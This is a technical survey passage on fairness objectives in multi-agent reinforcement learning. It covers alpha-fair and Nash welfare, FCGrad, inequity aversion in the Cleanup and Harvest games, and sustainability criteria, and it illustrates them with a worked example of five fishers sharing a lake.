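In a Prisoner's Dilemma where T is 4, R is 3, mutual defection yields 2 and S is 1, the required weight is 0.26 with logarithms and 0.5 with plain payoffs. Logarithms lower it because the exploiter's payoff rises by a third while its victim's falls by two-thirds. If every payoff is 10 higher, the exploiter gains only 8% and the victim loses 15%, so the required weight rises to about 0.44 with logarithms but stays at 0.5 with plain payoffs. A designer who uses logarithms therefore has to know where zero lies on the reward scale.

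The lower threshold makes cooperation easier to maintain, but logarithms also make it harder for a group that starts out defecting to recover, which this formula does not show. Suppose both players are defecting. With plain payoffs, switching to cooperation raises a player's reward if w is above 0.5. With logarithms, it does so only if w is above 1, because payoffs of 4 and 1 have the same product as payoffs of 2 and 2. For weights between 0.26 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, as in Stag Hunt.

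### Expected returns and expected welfare

As with maximin, a designer has to decide whether to average over chance before or after applying the welfare function. If a lottery at the start of the year gives all 600 tons to one fisher, chosen at random, the welfare of expected returns is the same as in A, but the expected Nash welfare is 0 because four fishers catch nothing whoever wins. *AETDICE* (2026) treats both criteria in one framework and notes that they lead to different optimal policies.

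For rules such as Nash welfare, which favour equal division, expected welfare cannot exceed the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a designer must instead maximise the welfare of expected returns, because the welfare function is not linear and expected welfare therefore cannot guarantee fairness. Non-linearity explains why the two criteria differ, but it doesn't show which is fairer.

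The better choice probably depends on whether good periods can make up for bad ones. If the lottery were held monthly, with 50 tons for the winner, at least one participant would still catch nothing in about one year out of three. It would almost never happen that someone caught nothing for ten years. A firm with savings could accept such a lottery, but a village that depends on this year's fish could not.

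A designer can also apply the welfare function to each time step separately. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends this when a combination of rewards is good or bad in itself at that moment, for example because it is dangerous. Applying the function this way would be a poor way to judge turn-taking. If the fishers take turns to catch the month's 50 tons, two get three turns a year and three get two. Nash welfare is then 118 tons when calculated for the whole year, but 0 when calculated for any single month.

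Expected welfare is also harder to maximise. Fan and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, unless a large class of problems believed to be hard turns out to be easy. In their proof, an agent hands out indivisible items one at a time. Finding the best policy means finding the division of the items with the highest Nash welfare, which researchers already knew to be hard. Maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns avoids this difficulty, provided the rules of the environment are known, because a policy can in effect split an item by giving each person a chance of receiving it.

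### Training on the fair objective

Many learning algorithms estimate an action's advantage, meaning how much more an agent can expect to earn by taking it than by acting as usual. An algorithm that maximises the group's total adds up the advantages of all agents. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* first divides each one by that agent's expected return raised to the fairness exponent:

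fair advantage = A₁/(ν + V₁)^α + A₂/(ν + V₂)^α + … + A_N/(ν + V_N)^α

Here A is an agent's advantage, V is its expected return over the episode, and ν is the small constant that prevents division by zero. If an action in C gives the poorest fisher 1 more ton and the richest 3 fewer, the result with α = 0 is 1 − 3 = −2, so the group learns to avoid it. With α = 1, the result is roughly 1/40 − 3/200 = +0.01, so the group learns to take it. The weights change during training as the poorest agent catches up.

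The method maximises the welfare of expected returns, so it would not penalise a group for drawing lots to decide who goes without the resource.

The division also makes learning more sensitive to errors. Suppose a fisher's true expected return is 40 tons, but the estimate is 20 half the time and 60 the other half. The estimates are right on average, but the average of 1/20 and 1/60 is a third higher than 1/40, so the fisher gets too much weight. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to avoid needing extra samples because of this bias. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples with its method, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and considerably more with earlier methods.

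Mandal and Gan found that when agents must learn how the environment works, the lower bound on their shortfall from the best policy grows exponentially with the number of agents under Nash welfare, but not under maximin or generalised Gini welfare. Much of that growth comes from measuring the shortfall in the product of the agents' returns. If each of N agents can earn up to 100, the product can reach 100^N.

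*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* builds two algorithms, fair HATRPO and fair HAPPO, from existing ones that maximise the group's total. The agents update their policies one after another in random order, and each takes account of the changes already made. In the idealised version, no round of updates lowers the fair objective, and the group approaches a point where no agent can raise that objective by changing only its own policy. The proof assumes that rewards are positive and that agents see the whole state, but agents in these games usually see only part of it.

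Such a point may still be bad. If all five fishers on the lake ask for 50 tons and one switches to 10, the lake still collapses and Nash welfare falls. The group can therefore get stuck in B even though every fisher is trying to maximise the same fair objective.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) presents a method called FCGrad. Each agent calculates one change to its policy that would raise its own return and another that would raise the group's average. If the two are compatible, the agent uses a weighted average of them. If they conflict, it uses the change that raises whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. An agent that is behind the group thus improves its own return without lowering the average, and one that is ahead raises the average without lowering its own return.

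Kim and Sycara prove that every agent's return converges to the group average, provided such conflicts keep occurring, which they concede may not happen in practice. Their result concerns equal returns, which can differ a good deal from proportional fairness. In their coin game, 15 of every 16 coins are green and the rest red. The green agent and the red agent each earn 1 for any coin, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent 2. If the agents collect every coin, the best average rewards per coin under each rule are:

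| Rule | Green agent | Red agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Equal returns | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The two agents trained with FCGrad earned nearly identical returns. Their Gini coefficient was 0.01, compared with 0.47 for agents trained on the group's average.

### Results in Cleanup

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup, each with its own neural network. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, so an agent that started near the apples had an advantage. One group maximised the sum of returns and another maximised proportional fairness, and agents in both groups gave full weight to others. By the end of training, the proportional-fairness group ate about 120 apples per episode and the other group about 40. In the group trained on the sum, only two agents learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned the river or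 did nothing. That group's Gini coefficient was close to 0.8, which suggests that one of the two harvesters took around four-fifths of the apples.

If both groups learned perfectly, training on a fair objective could not produce a higher total yield than training on the sum, since 120 apples score higher than 40 under the sum. The group trained on the sum must therefore have failed to find the higher-scoring behaviour. According to the researchers, its agents settled into fixed roles because they were rewarded for other agents' apples whatever they did themselves. Under proportional fairness, dividing each advantage by the expected return reduces the influence of agents that already eat a lot. It probably also gives an agent with almost no apples a strong signal when it first finds some.

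Other results from the same study fit this explanation. When the researchers varied the weight on others under proportional fairness, a weight of 0.7 gave the highest total, and full weight gave the lowest total and the least equal division. Willis and colleagues likewise found that groups did somewhat worse with the full team reward than with a smaller weight. Xu and colleagues add that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to make them scarce, so we can learn little from the experiment about competition for a scarce resource.

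In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, the same researchers compared fair HATRPO and fair HAPPO with the original algorithms, which maximise the total, in episodes of 500 steps, and the threefold advantage disappeared. They call the efficiency gain in Cleanup "minimal", and their earlier proportional-fairness algorithm seemed to do better than the new ones. The large gain in the first study was therefore probably due in part to a weak baseline, although the longer episodes may also help explain the difference.

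Fairness improved as the exponent rose from 0.5 to 1 and 1.5. But training became unstable above 1, and fair HAPPO's total dropped sharply several times at 1.5. At high exponents, the objective depends mostly on the agent doing worst, and if that agent fails to explore, the whole group gets an erratic signal.

Other fair methods have reduced the total in other tasks. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues tested three such methods, including one based on generalised Gini welfare, on job scheduling and two similar problems. All three earned less in total than agents trained only on their own rewards. Agents trained on the group's average reward also did worse than these selfish agents, so the sum is not always the easier objective to learn from.

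Kim and Sycara placed four agents in Cleanup, two starting near the waste and two near the apples, and averaged their results over four training runs. When the reward was the group's average, one of the agents that started near the waste spent most of its time cleaning, while one that started near the orchard took most of the apples. FCGrad achieved a similar total with much more equal returns, and had the highest geometric mean and minimum of the seven methods tested. Selfish agents failed to learn the task, as did inequity-averse agents, which receive a penalty when rewards differ.

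| Method in Cleanup | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Group average | 0.56 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.54 |
| Own reward | 0.52 |
| Weighted average, no handling of conflicts | 0.27 |
| FCGrad | 0.22 |

The simple weighted average, which has no special handling of conflicts, produced most of the improvement in equality. It puts 70% of the weight on the group's average return and 30% on the agent's own. With four agents, this corresponds to a weight on others of about 0.37, close to the 0.40 to 0.50 that Willis and colleagues estimated for a seven-player version of the game.

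A division of labour can arise even between two agents. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), in most pairs trained with a standard algorithm, one agent did most of the cleaning and the other ate almost all the apples. Adding preferences for altruism and fairness to the reward made the returns more equal and encouraged both agents to clean. Pairs with these preferences learned more slowly but ended with a higher total.

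### Results in Harvest

A fair objective has less to correct in Harvest, because every agent can pick apples and none has to leave the orchard to do unrewarded work. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, the fair algorithms collected slightly more apples than the originals and shared them more equally. A higher exponent again made returns more equal, except for fair HAPPO at 1.5. The earlier proportional-fairness algorithm matched fair HATRPO on both measures. It collected more apples than fair HAPPO but divided them less equally. The plots show variation over the course of training, not between separate runs, so these small differences may be due to chance.

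As the agents learned to harvest efficiently, they began to run out of apples earlier in the episode, as in the tragedy phase that Perolat and colleagues observed. They then learned to make the apples last for all 500 steps. This happened with every algorithm tested, including those that maximised the total, so the orchard's survival was not due to the fair objective.

Kim and Sycara again gave two of their four agents a head start by placing them near the apples. With the group's average as the reward, those two collected more than the others, and the Gini coefficient was 0.18. FCGrad reduced it to 0.09 and had the highest average, geometric mean and minimum return. The inequity-averse agents were slightly more equal, but they collected few apples. The geometric mean reflects this difference in yield, whereas the Gini coefficient measures only how equal the returns are.

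However, a high geometric mean does not show that agents have learned to consider one another. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes a control group in Commons Harvest whose agents rescaled their own rewards and received no information about the other agents' rewards. This group had the highest Nash welfare and minimum return of all the learners tested in that game.

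## Inequity aversion: penalising differences between agents

Under alpha-fair welfare, the value of an extra ton depends on how much the fisher who gets it already has. A designer can instead penalise gaps between agents by reducing an agent's reward when it earns more or less than the others. The idea comes from experimental economics. Fehr and Schmidt used it in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) to explain why people share or cooperate in some experiments and act selfishly in others.

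### Envy and guilt

For N people with payoffs R₁ to R_N, the utility of person i is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ − a × Σⱼ max(Rⱼ − Rᵢ, 0) / (N − 1) − b × Σⱼ max(Rᵢ − Rⱼ, 0) / (N − 1)

where a is the envy weight and b is the guilt weight. The envy term adds up how far person i is behind everyone who has more, and the guilt term adds up how far person i is ahead of everyone who has less. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the penalties from growing just because the group is larger. For artificial agents, "envy" and "guilt" only indicate the direction of the gap.

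Fehr and Schmidt assume that the guilt weight is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than the envy weight. In a two-person case, a richer person with a guilt weight of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At a weight of 1, the richer person would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on the envy weight. A poorer person with an envy weight of 4 would give up a dollar to make the richer one lose $1.25.

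The formula describes each person's preference rather than the welfare of the group. In outcome C (unequal restraint), the five fishers catch 200, 160, 120, 80 and 40 tons. Suppose the top two even out their catches at 180 each. The middle fisher was 80 and 40 tons behind them and is now 60 tons behind each, so its utility stays the same. Generalised Gini welfare would rise, because the group has become more equal. Fehr and Schmidt call the preference "self-centered" because people compare themselves with others but don't mind inequality among those others.

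"A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation" applies the model to a game in which people contribute money to a common fund and each unit contributed pays every player a fraction of a unit. Across the collected experiments, which had 1,042 participants, 73% contributed nothing in the final round. In one experiment where participants could pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything. The model can explain both results. If each unit contributed pays every player half a unit, a player with a guilt weight below 0.5 never contributes voluntarily, and two such players in a group of five are enough to stop all contributions. With punishment, one player with enough guilt to cooperate and enough envy to punish can keep everyone contributing. In that equilibrium, the threat is enough that nobody gets punished.

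### From payoffs to running totals

The formula needs one payoff per person, but agents in a Markov game collect rewards at different times. If an agent eats an apple now and its neighbour eats one two steps later, comparing their rewards at each step would show two gaps, although they have done equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed running totals. At each step t, agent j's total is

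eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where rⱼ(t) is its latest reward, γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. The training reward is the agent's latest reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, calculated from these totals instead of from payoffs.

If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it, and still adds about 0.35 ten steps later. Its contributions over all steps sum to 10. An agent that is ahead of everyone, with a guilt weight of 0.05, therefore receives a total penalty of 0.5 for eating one more apple. If γλ is 0.95, the penalty is 1, which cancels the value of the apple. A small guilt weight can therefore have a strong effect, and weights from games with different smoothing are not comparable.

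Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. They tested envy and guilt separately, in groups of five agents that learned independently. In Harvest and Cleanup, agents could fine each other, which took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

### Envy in Harvest

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. Penalising just one of the five agents for earning less than the others was enough to keep the apples from running out. That agent fined those that overharvested, and they learned to take less.

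Imposing the fine benefits the sender because of the envy weight. With five agents, every point by which another agent is ahead reduces the envious agent's reward by 5/4 = 1.25 per step. Removing a lead of 5 points therefore adds 6.25 to the sender's reward in the first step. The fine lowers that reward by 1 point directly, and by at most another 3.75 because it puts the sender 1 point further behind the other three agents. An agent rewarded only for its own apples gets no such immediate benefit.

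The orchard survived, but the group lost so much of its return to fines that Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as "grossly inefficient". Each fine destroys 51 points. The agents ate many more apples than selfish learners did, but the gain in total return was much smaller. In Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, the players already know that defectors will be punished. Learning agents have to learn this by being fined, and they keep experimenting, so some fining is probably unavoidable during training.

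Guilt brought only a small improvement in Harvest, even when all five agents had it.

### Guilt in Cleanup

The results were reversed in Cleanup, where agents must leave the orchard to clean a river before apples can grow. Groups of five guilty agents earned a much higher total than groups of selfish agents. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group did not need fines. Envy had no such benefit, and guilt worked only if a large proportion of the group had it.

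Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what each penalty encourages an agent to do. In Cleanup, a guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. An envious agent can fine those in the orchard, but being fined for eating doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents need to refrain from eating, and a fine discourages eating directly. Guilt is a noisy signal there because the gaps between agents depend on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly.

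Their simplified algebra also shows why guilt needs company. Suppose that, in the short term, cooperators earn c and defectors earn more, d. If a share s of a large group cooperates, the average is d − s(d − c), so a guilty defector is ahead of the average by s(d − c). The penalty outweighs the benefit of defecting when

b × s > 1

If nobody cooperates, a defector gets no more reward than the others and so incurs no guilt penalty, whatever its guilt weight. With an accumulated guilt weight of 2, at least half the group must be cooperating for guilt to work. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning in Cleanup produces several cooperators, while agents in Harvest first learn to defect. Envy can work even when agents start by defecting, provided that the envious ones learn to fine.

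### The timing of the penalty

Agents struggle to learn that stripping a patch causes damage many steps later. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion acts as an "early warning system" because the gap between agents' rewards opens at the moment of overuse. A guilty agent is penalised at once, and an envious one has an immediate reason to fine the offender.

In the five-fisher lake, a gap between catches can be an early sign of depletion. If one fisher takes 11 tons a month and the other four take 10 each, the 1-ton gap appears in the first month and the lake is empty in the sixth.

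To test this explanation, the researchers delivered the same penalties after a delay. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer helped in Harvest. This is good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence that the agents had been learning about future depletion, since any delayed signal is harder to connect with the action that caused it. The agents may only have learned to avoid an immediate penalty.

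The warning also depends on some fishers catching more than others. If each of the five fishers takes 11 tons a month, the lake starts the following months with 90, 70 and 30 tons, and they empty it in the fourth month. No fisher receives an envy or guilt penalty, because their catches are always equal.

Neither penalty helps the fishers escape from B (immediate depletion), in which everyone asks for 50 tons and gets 20. If one fisher asks for only 10, it gets 10 and the others get 22.5 each. With an envy weight of 5, its utility falls from 20 to 10 − 5 × 12.5 = −52.5. Because the lake has no fines, an envious fisher can only avoid falling behind the others by fishing as much as they do.

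Guilt could help if the fishers already cooperate but count only their catch from the first four months. Each fisher then catches 40 tons under joint restraint, while a lone defector catches about 54 and leaves the others with 14 each. A guilt weight of 0.35 removes the temptation to defect, since 54 − 0.35 × 40 = 40. A weight of 0.13 on the others' catches would be enough, because it applies to the full 104 tons that the other four lose, whereas the guilt weight applies only to the defector's average lead of 40 tons.

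### Equal ruin and unequal restraint

A designer might be tempted to add up the agents' utilities and use the result to judge the group. Applied to the whole year's catches in C, the best-performing weights give these results:

| Catch (tons) | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 5 | 195 |
| 160 | 50 | 3 | 107 |
| 120 | 150 | 1.5 | −31.5 |
| 80 | 300 | 0.5 | −220.5 |
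| 40 | 500 | 0 | −460 |

The utilities in C add up to −410. In B every fisher catches 20 tons, nobody pays a penalty, and the utilities add up to 100. The sum therefore ranks B, where the fishers destroy the lake, above C, where they preserve it, even though every fisher catches at least twice as much in C. E (one fisher shut out) scores about −158, also below B. Hughes and colleagues used the penalties only for training and judged their groups by the rewards from the environment.

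Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) considers the view that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, then a natural disaster that makes the better-off as badly off as everyone else must be an improvement in one way, even though it benefits nobody. Similarly, if some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be an improvement in one way, and many people find these conclusions absurd.

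One reply to the levelling down objection is that equality is only one value among several. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than one where everyone is, but denies that we should blind everybody: "Equality is not all that matters." In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection without giving up or seriously revising their view. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive.

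This reply does not defend the ranking of B above C, which concerns what is better overall. Parfit distinguishes moderate egalitarians, who think a gain to some people that harms nobody always outweighs the resulting inequality, from strong egalitarians, who think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even if everyone is better off. The sum of utilities can represent either view:

Sum of utilities = total catch − (a + b) × (sum of the gaps between all pairs) / (N − 1)

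An extra ton for the fisher who is furthest ahead changes this sum by 1 − (a + b). If the weights add up to less than 1, any gain that harms nobody raises the sum, as a moderate would want. With weights of 5 and 0.05, the extra ton lowers the sum by 4.05. On the lake, C falls below B once the weights add up to more than 2.5. If the weights add up to 0.8, the formula for five fishers is the same as the Sustainability Index of Lee and colleagues, which scores C at 440 and B at 100.

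Keeping the weights small solves the problem for the group's score, but not for the individual agent. With any positive envy weight, an agent that is behind gets a higher reward when someone ahead of it loses, even if nobody collects more. Hughes and colleagues observed this in a small two-player game. One player started with twice as many apples, and the other could press a button that removed all of those not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though it brought them no apples. In two related games, guilty agents pressed buttons that gave apples to the other player, even when the apples came out of their own supply.

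Parfit's alternative to egalitarianism, the Priority View, holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms. He compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. Alpha-fair welfare with a positive exponent has this structure because each agent's contribution depends only on its own return, so destroying one agent's catch can never raise the total.

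### Exploitation and retaliation

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are "quite exploitable". In Cleanup, an agent without guilt can stay in the orchard and eat the apples that the others' cleaning has produced. The other agents' guilt reduces their own rewards when they are ahead, but gives the selfish agent no reason to help. The designer therefore also has to tune how many agents have each preference.

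Envy can cause the opposite problem, in which too many agents fine each other. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* retested the method of Hughes and colleagues with a different learning algorithm, and its results, averaged over eight runs, support the original finding. In Clean Up with five agents, the inequity-averse group earned a total of 964 points and the selfish group 248. The poorest agent earned 96 points in the inequity-averse group and 5 in the selfish group.

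In Harvest, by contrast, a group of seven inequity-averse agents had a total return of −1,935, while selfish learners earned 211. The 95% confidence interval extends about 4,600 points either side of the average, so a few runs with very many fines may account for much of the loss. The inequity-averse agents ate their apples slightly later, at step 88 on average compared with step 46, but this was still very early in a 1,000-step episode, so they did not sustain the orchard. Every agent in this group was inequity-averse, which may have led to more retaliation than in a group with one envious agent.

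In Clean Up, the group of seven agents did much worse than the smaller groups, with a total of 345 compared with 820 for three agents and 964 for five. The researchers suggest that more agents mean more comparisons in which an agent can be behind, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Kim and Sycara's inequity-averse agents did badly in both apple games, but in the coin game they had a Gini coefficient of 0.12, compared with 0.51 for selfish agents. The published formula compares rewards without smoothing them. If the researchers' code did the same, this may have weakened the method in games where rewards arrive at different times.

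### Rewards that depend on the past

A reward that compares running totals depends on what everyone earned earlier, unlike the rewards in an ordinary Markov game. Eating the same apple in the same orchard can therefore bring a high training reward on one occasion and a low one on another. To an agent that sees only the orchard, the reward rules seem to keep changing, in addition to the changes caused by other agents' learning. To address this, Hughes and colleagues show each agent everyone's running total at every step, so it can learn how the totals affect its reward.

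Past rewards can also be a poor guide to who is doing well. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* points out that an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has been cleaning, although the cleaner may be about to eat the apples it helped grow. In every preliminary run with a strong guilt weight, agents stopped eating and the group harvested nothing.

The researchers corrected this by adding an estimate of future reward to each running total. In the same experiment, they also removed the need to see other agents' rewards, which may be private outside a simulation. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then used the same model on the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have received in their place. Agents still had access to one another's observations and actions during training.

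In Clean Up, these agents earned a total of 1,353, compared with 964 for agents that saw the true rewards but did not look ahead. The poorest agent earned 252 instead of 96, and all five did roughly equal shares of the cleaning. The correction failed when each agent saw only a small area around itself instead of the whole map. Cooperation collapsed, mainly because estimates of future reward from different parts of the map created false gaps.

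Other researchers have changed what agents compare. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scales each agent's reward by how much that agent has affected the current state, estimated by imagining it absent a moment earlier. Among agents that have earned equally little, the method gives more consideration to those that had less influence. It achieved a higher total reward than ordinary inequity aversion. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), agents playing Clean Up mainly avoid having a worse reputation than their peers, and secondarily avoid contributing much more than their peers do. An agent with these preferences has a reason to clean even if it has collected no more apples than anyone else.

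### Combining altruism with fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a 2022 conference paper posted online in 2026, replaces the penalties with a formula based on expected future returns. When these returns are positive, an agent's utility is

U = (v₁R₁^ρ + v₂R₂^ρ + … + v_N R_N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights v set how much the agent cares about itself and each of the others. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and lower values of ρ favour more equal returns. The formula is the generalised mean from alpha-fair welfare, except that each agent can weight itself differently from the others. Here ρ equals 1 minus the fairness exponent. Negative returns are treated separately.

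With positive weights, this utility rises whenever anyone's return rises and nobody's falls. Every agent therefore prefers C to B, and none gains from destroying another's apples. The agents in the main experiments were also very altruistic, giving their own return a weight of 0.3 and their partner's 0.7.

The researchers trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, with ten runs per method:

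| Training reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

With the normal cleaning beam, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the new reward and in three of ten with inequity aversion. Raising the altruism setting increased the total amount of cleaning, while raising the fairness setting mainly divided the work and the apples more equally.

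The main Harvest test also had only two agents, and every method used the same random seed, so it is weak evidence about larger groups. The pair trained on altruism and fairness earned 0.72 points per step and harvested at a steady rate throughout the episode. Pairs trained on the average reward earned 0.58, selfish pairs 0.49 and inequity-averse pairs 0.43. The selfish and inequity-averse pairs had hardly any apples left at the end.

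A further test used five agents and varied only ρ, the strength of the fairness preference. Values between 1 and −1 made no significant difference to the total. At −10 the group did better, but its performance still declined during training. The researchers conclude that fairness is less effective than altruism in Harvest because equality is easy to achieve there. The selfish pair had an equality score of 0.99 even though it had nearly stripped the orchard, so there was almost no inequality for a fairness preference to correct.

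## Protecting the resource by penalty, constraint or longer horizon

The sum of returns, maximin and Nash welfare all rank D (late depletion) above A (equal restraint), because each fisher catches 130 tons in D and 120 in A. Penalties for inequality don't change the ranking, since all five fishers catch the same amount as one another in each case. These rules compare only what the agents catch, and emptying the lake in D doesn't reduce any fisher's catch within the year.

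A designer might want to protect the lake because the same five fishers will need it again, or because other people will. In the first case, a twelve-month return measures the fishers' interests poorly, and counting more months can correct this. In the second, the welfare function leaves out the people who lose from depletion, and measuring the fishers' returns more accurately doesn't add them.

Suppose five newcomers take over the lake for a second year. If the first group empties it, the newcomers catch nothing, and the ten fishers catch 650 tons between them. If the first group follows A, the newcomers can catch 650 tons, for a joint total of 1,250. The lowest return rises from 0 to 120 tons, and Nash welfare from 0 to about 125. Counting the newcomers therefore makes restraint in the first year score higher under all three rules. Emptying the lake in the second year still scores higher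 unless the designer also counts a third group, and so on.

### Lengthening the horizon

A sole owner benefits from conserving the lake only if the discount factor γ exceeds one half, because each ton left in the lake, up to 50 tons, becomes two by the next month. If each unit left grows into g units by the next step, the threshold is 1/g.

Even a very impatient owner would therefore conserve the lake. Conserving a resource that grows more slowly takes far more patience. *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024) simulates a resource that grows by 0.5% per step, which puts the threshold for γ at about 0.995. An owner who used the common setting of γ = 0.99 and counted only units harvested would run the resource down as fast as possible.

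Without discounting, a longer episode postpones depletion but doesn't prevent it. Over T months the group can catch at most 50T + 50 tons, and it gets the last 50 by emptying the lake. Over ten years, that is 6,050 tons instead of 6,000. A random end works better. If each month has a one-in-twelve chance of being the last, an episode still lasts twelve months on average, but the fishers never know that they have reached the final month. A ton left in the lake has an eleven-in-twelve chance of becoming two, so in any month leaving it gives a higher expected catch than taking it.

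These calculations assume a sole owner. Under the earlier assumptions, five fishers sharing the lake limit their catch at γ = 1 only if each also gives the others' catch a weight of at least 0.38.

The experiment by Payne and colleagues shows the same difference between one agent and several. Each agent uses 2 units of energy per step to stay alive and can gather up to 5. At the starting stock of 500 units per agent, the resource grows by 2.5 units per agent each step, so it can support everyone if they gather little more than they need. The agents had to learn within a single lifetime. A memory of the last 25 observations helped a lone agent, which often gathered less once the stock began to fall. In groups of ten, agents with the same memory cut back too late and survived all 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs.

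### Counting later generations

A designer who wants the reward to include every later user must account for an endless number of them. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare policies that affect all future generations, and they usually solve it by discounting.

Page (1977), in *Equitable Use of the Resource Base*, called this a "dictatorship of the present". Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, defined the phrase precisely: whenever the criterion ranks one plan above another, there is some date after which nothing that happens can reverse the ranking. A discounted sum has this property at any constant discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.9 a month, a full lake is worth 500 tons to the group, and losing it permanently after ten years reduces that value by about 1.6 kilograms.

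The long-run average does not discount future rewards. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) gives axioms that lead to this criterion, and notes the complaint that discounting neglects later generations even when the discount factor is close to 1. But Chichilnisky objects that the long-run average is a dictatorship of the future. For example, a plan that bans fishing for a thousand years and then allows sustainable fishing scores as well as one that allows sustainable fishing from the start.

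Chichilnisky requires a criterion to avoid both dictatorships and to improve whenever any generation is better off. She proves that, under some regularity conditions, every such criterion has the form

W = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + … + L

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the generations' utilities, the weights k are positive and have a finite sum, and L depends only on the very long run. For example, L could be a multiple of the level at which utility finally settles.

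The weakness of this criterion is that there may be no best plan. Suppose a planner discounts at γ = 0.4 and adds a bonus for the long-run monthly catch. Discounting favours running the lake down to 5 tons, the smallest stock that can recover, and then taking 5 tons a month. The bonus favours eventually restoring the lake, which takes three months without fishing. Delaying the restoration by another month always scores higher, because the lost catch is discounted more and the bonus stays the same, but never restoring the lake forfeits the bonus.

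*A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) raises this objection and adds that successive planners will disagree about the best plan. If this year's planner schedules the restoration for next year, next year's planner will apply the same criterion and postpone it again. Chichilnisky herself shows that, in a standard model of a renewable resource, an optimum exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. She cites tentative evidence that people discount this way, at 15% a year or more over the next few years but only about 2% over a century.

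In 1974, the economist Robert Solow asked what maximin would require if each generation counted as one agent. Maximin works well on a full lake with a new generation every month, since each generation catches 50 tons. If the lake starts with only 10 tons, the first generation must catch 5 and leave 5, which grow back to 10, and every later generation must do the same. If three generations caught nothing, the lake could recover and almost all later ones could catch 50 tons, but maximin doesn't allow this because those three would be worse off.

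Rawls had reservations about applying maximin across generations. He suggested a vaguer principle that balances what people think it reasonable to ask of their parents against what they would do for their children. *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* proposes a compromise that is sensitive to the least advantaged, the present and the future, and shows that an optimal path exists in a familiar growth model.

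Page drew a more practical conclusion from Rawls. People who did not know which generation they belonged to would want each generation to pass on the resource base it had inherited. A reward designer can apply this principle by setting a minimum stock, which does not require solving the problem of infinite sums.

### The cost of a floor

Suppose the fishers must leave at least a certain number of tons after every harvest. The most they can catch in twelve months is then:

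| Floor (tons) | Highest total catch (tons) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 650 |
| 25 | 625 |
| 50 | 600 |
| 60 | 480 |
| 80 | 240 |

Up to 50 tons, raising the floor by 1 ton reduces the year's catch by 1 ton. The fishers would leave 50 tons in each of the first eleven months anyway, because that gives the most growth, so the floor affects only the twelfth. Above 50 tons, raising the floor by 1 ton reduces the year's catch by 12 tons. The lake can't hold more than 100 tons, so the extra fish produce no extra growth, and the fishers have to forgo them every month.

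A floor of 50 tons therefore reduces the catch to 8% below the highest possible, and a floor of 60 reduces it to 26% below. The higher floor may still make sense as a safety margin. If the fishers meant to leave 50 tons and accidentally took 46 too many, only 4 would remain and the lake would collapse. With a floor of 60, the same mistake would leave 14 tons, and the stock would recover.

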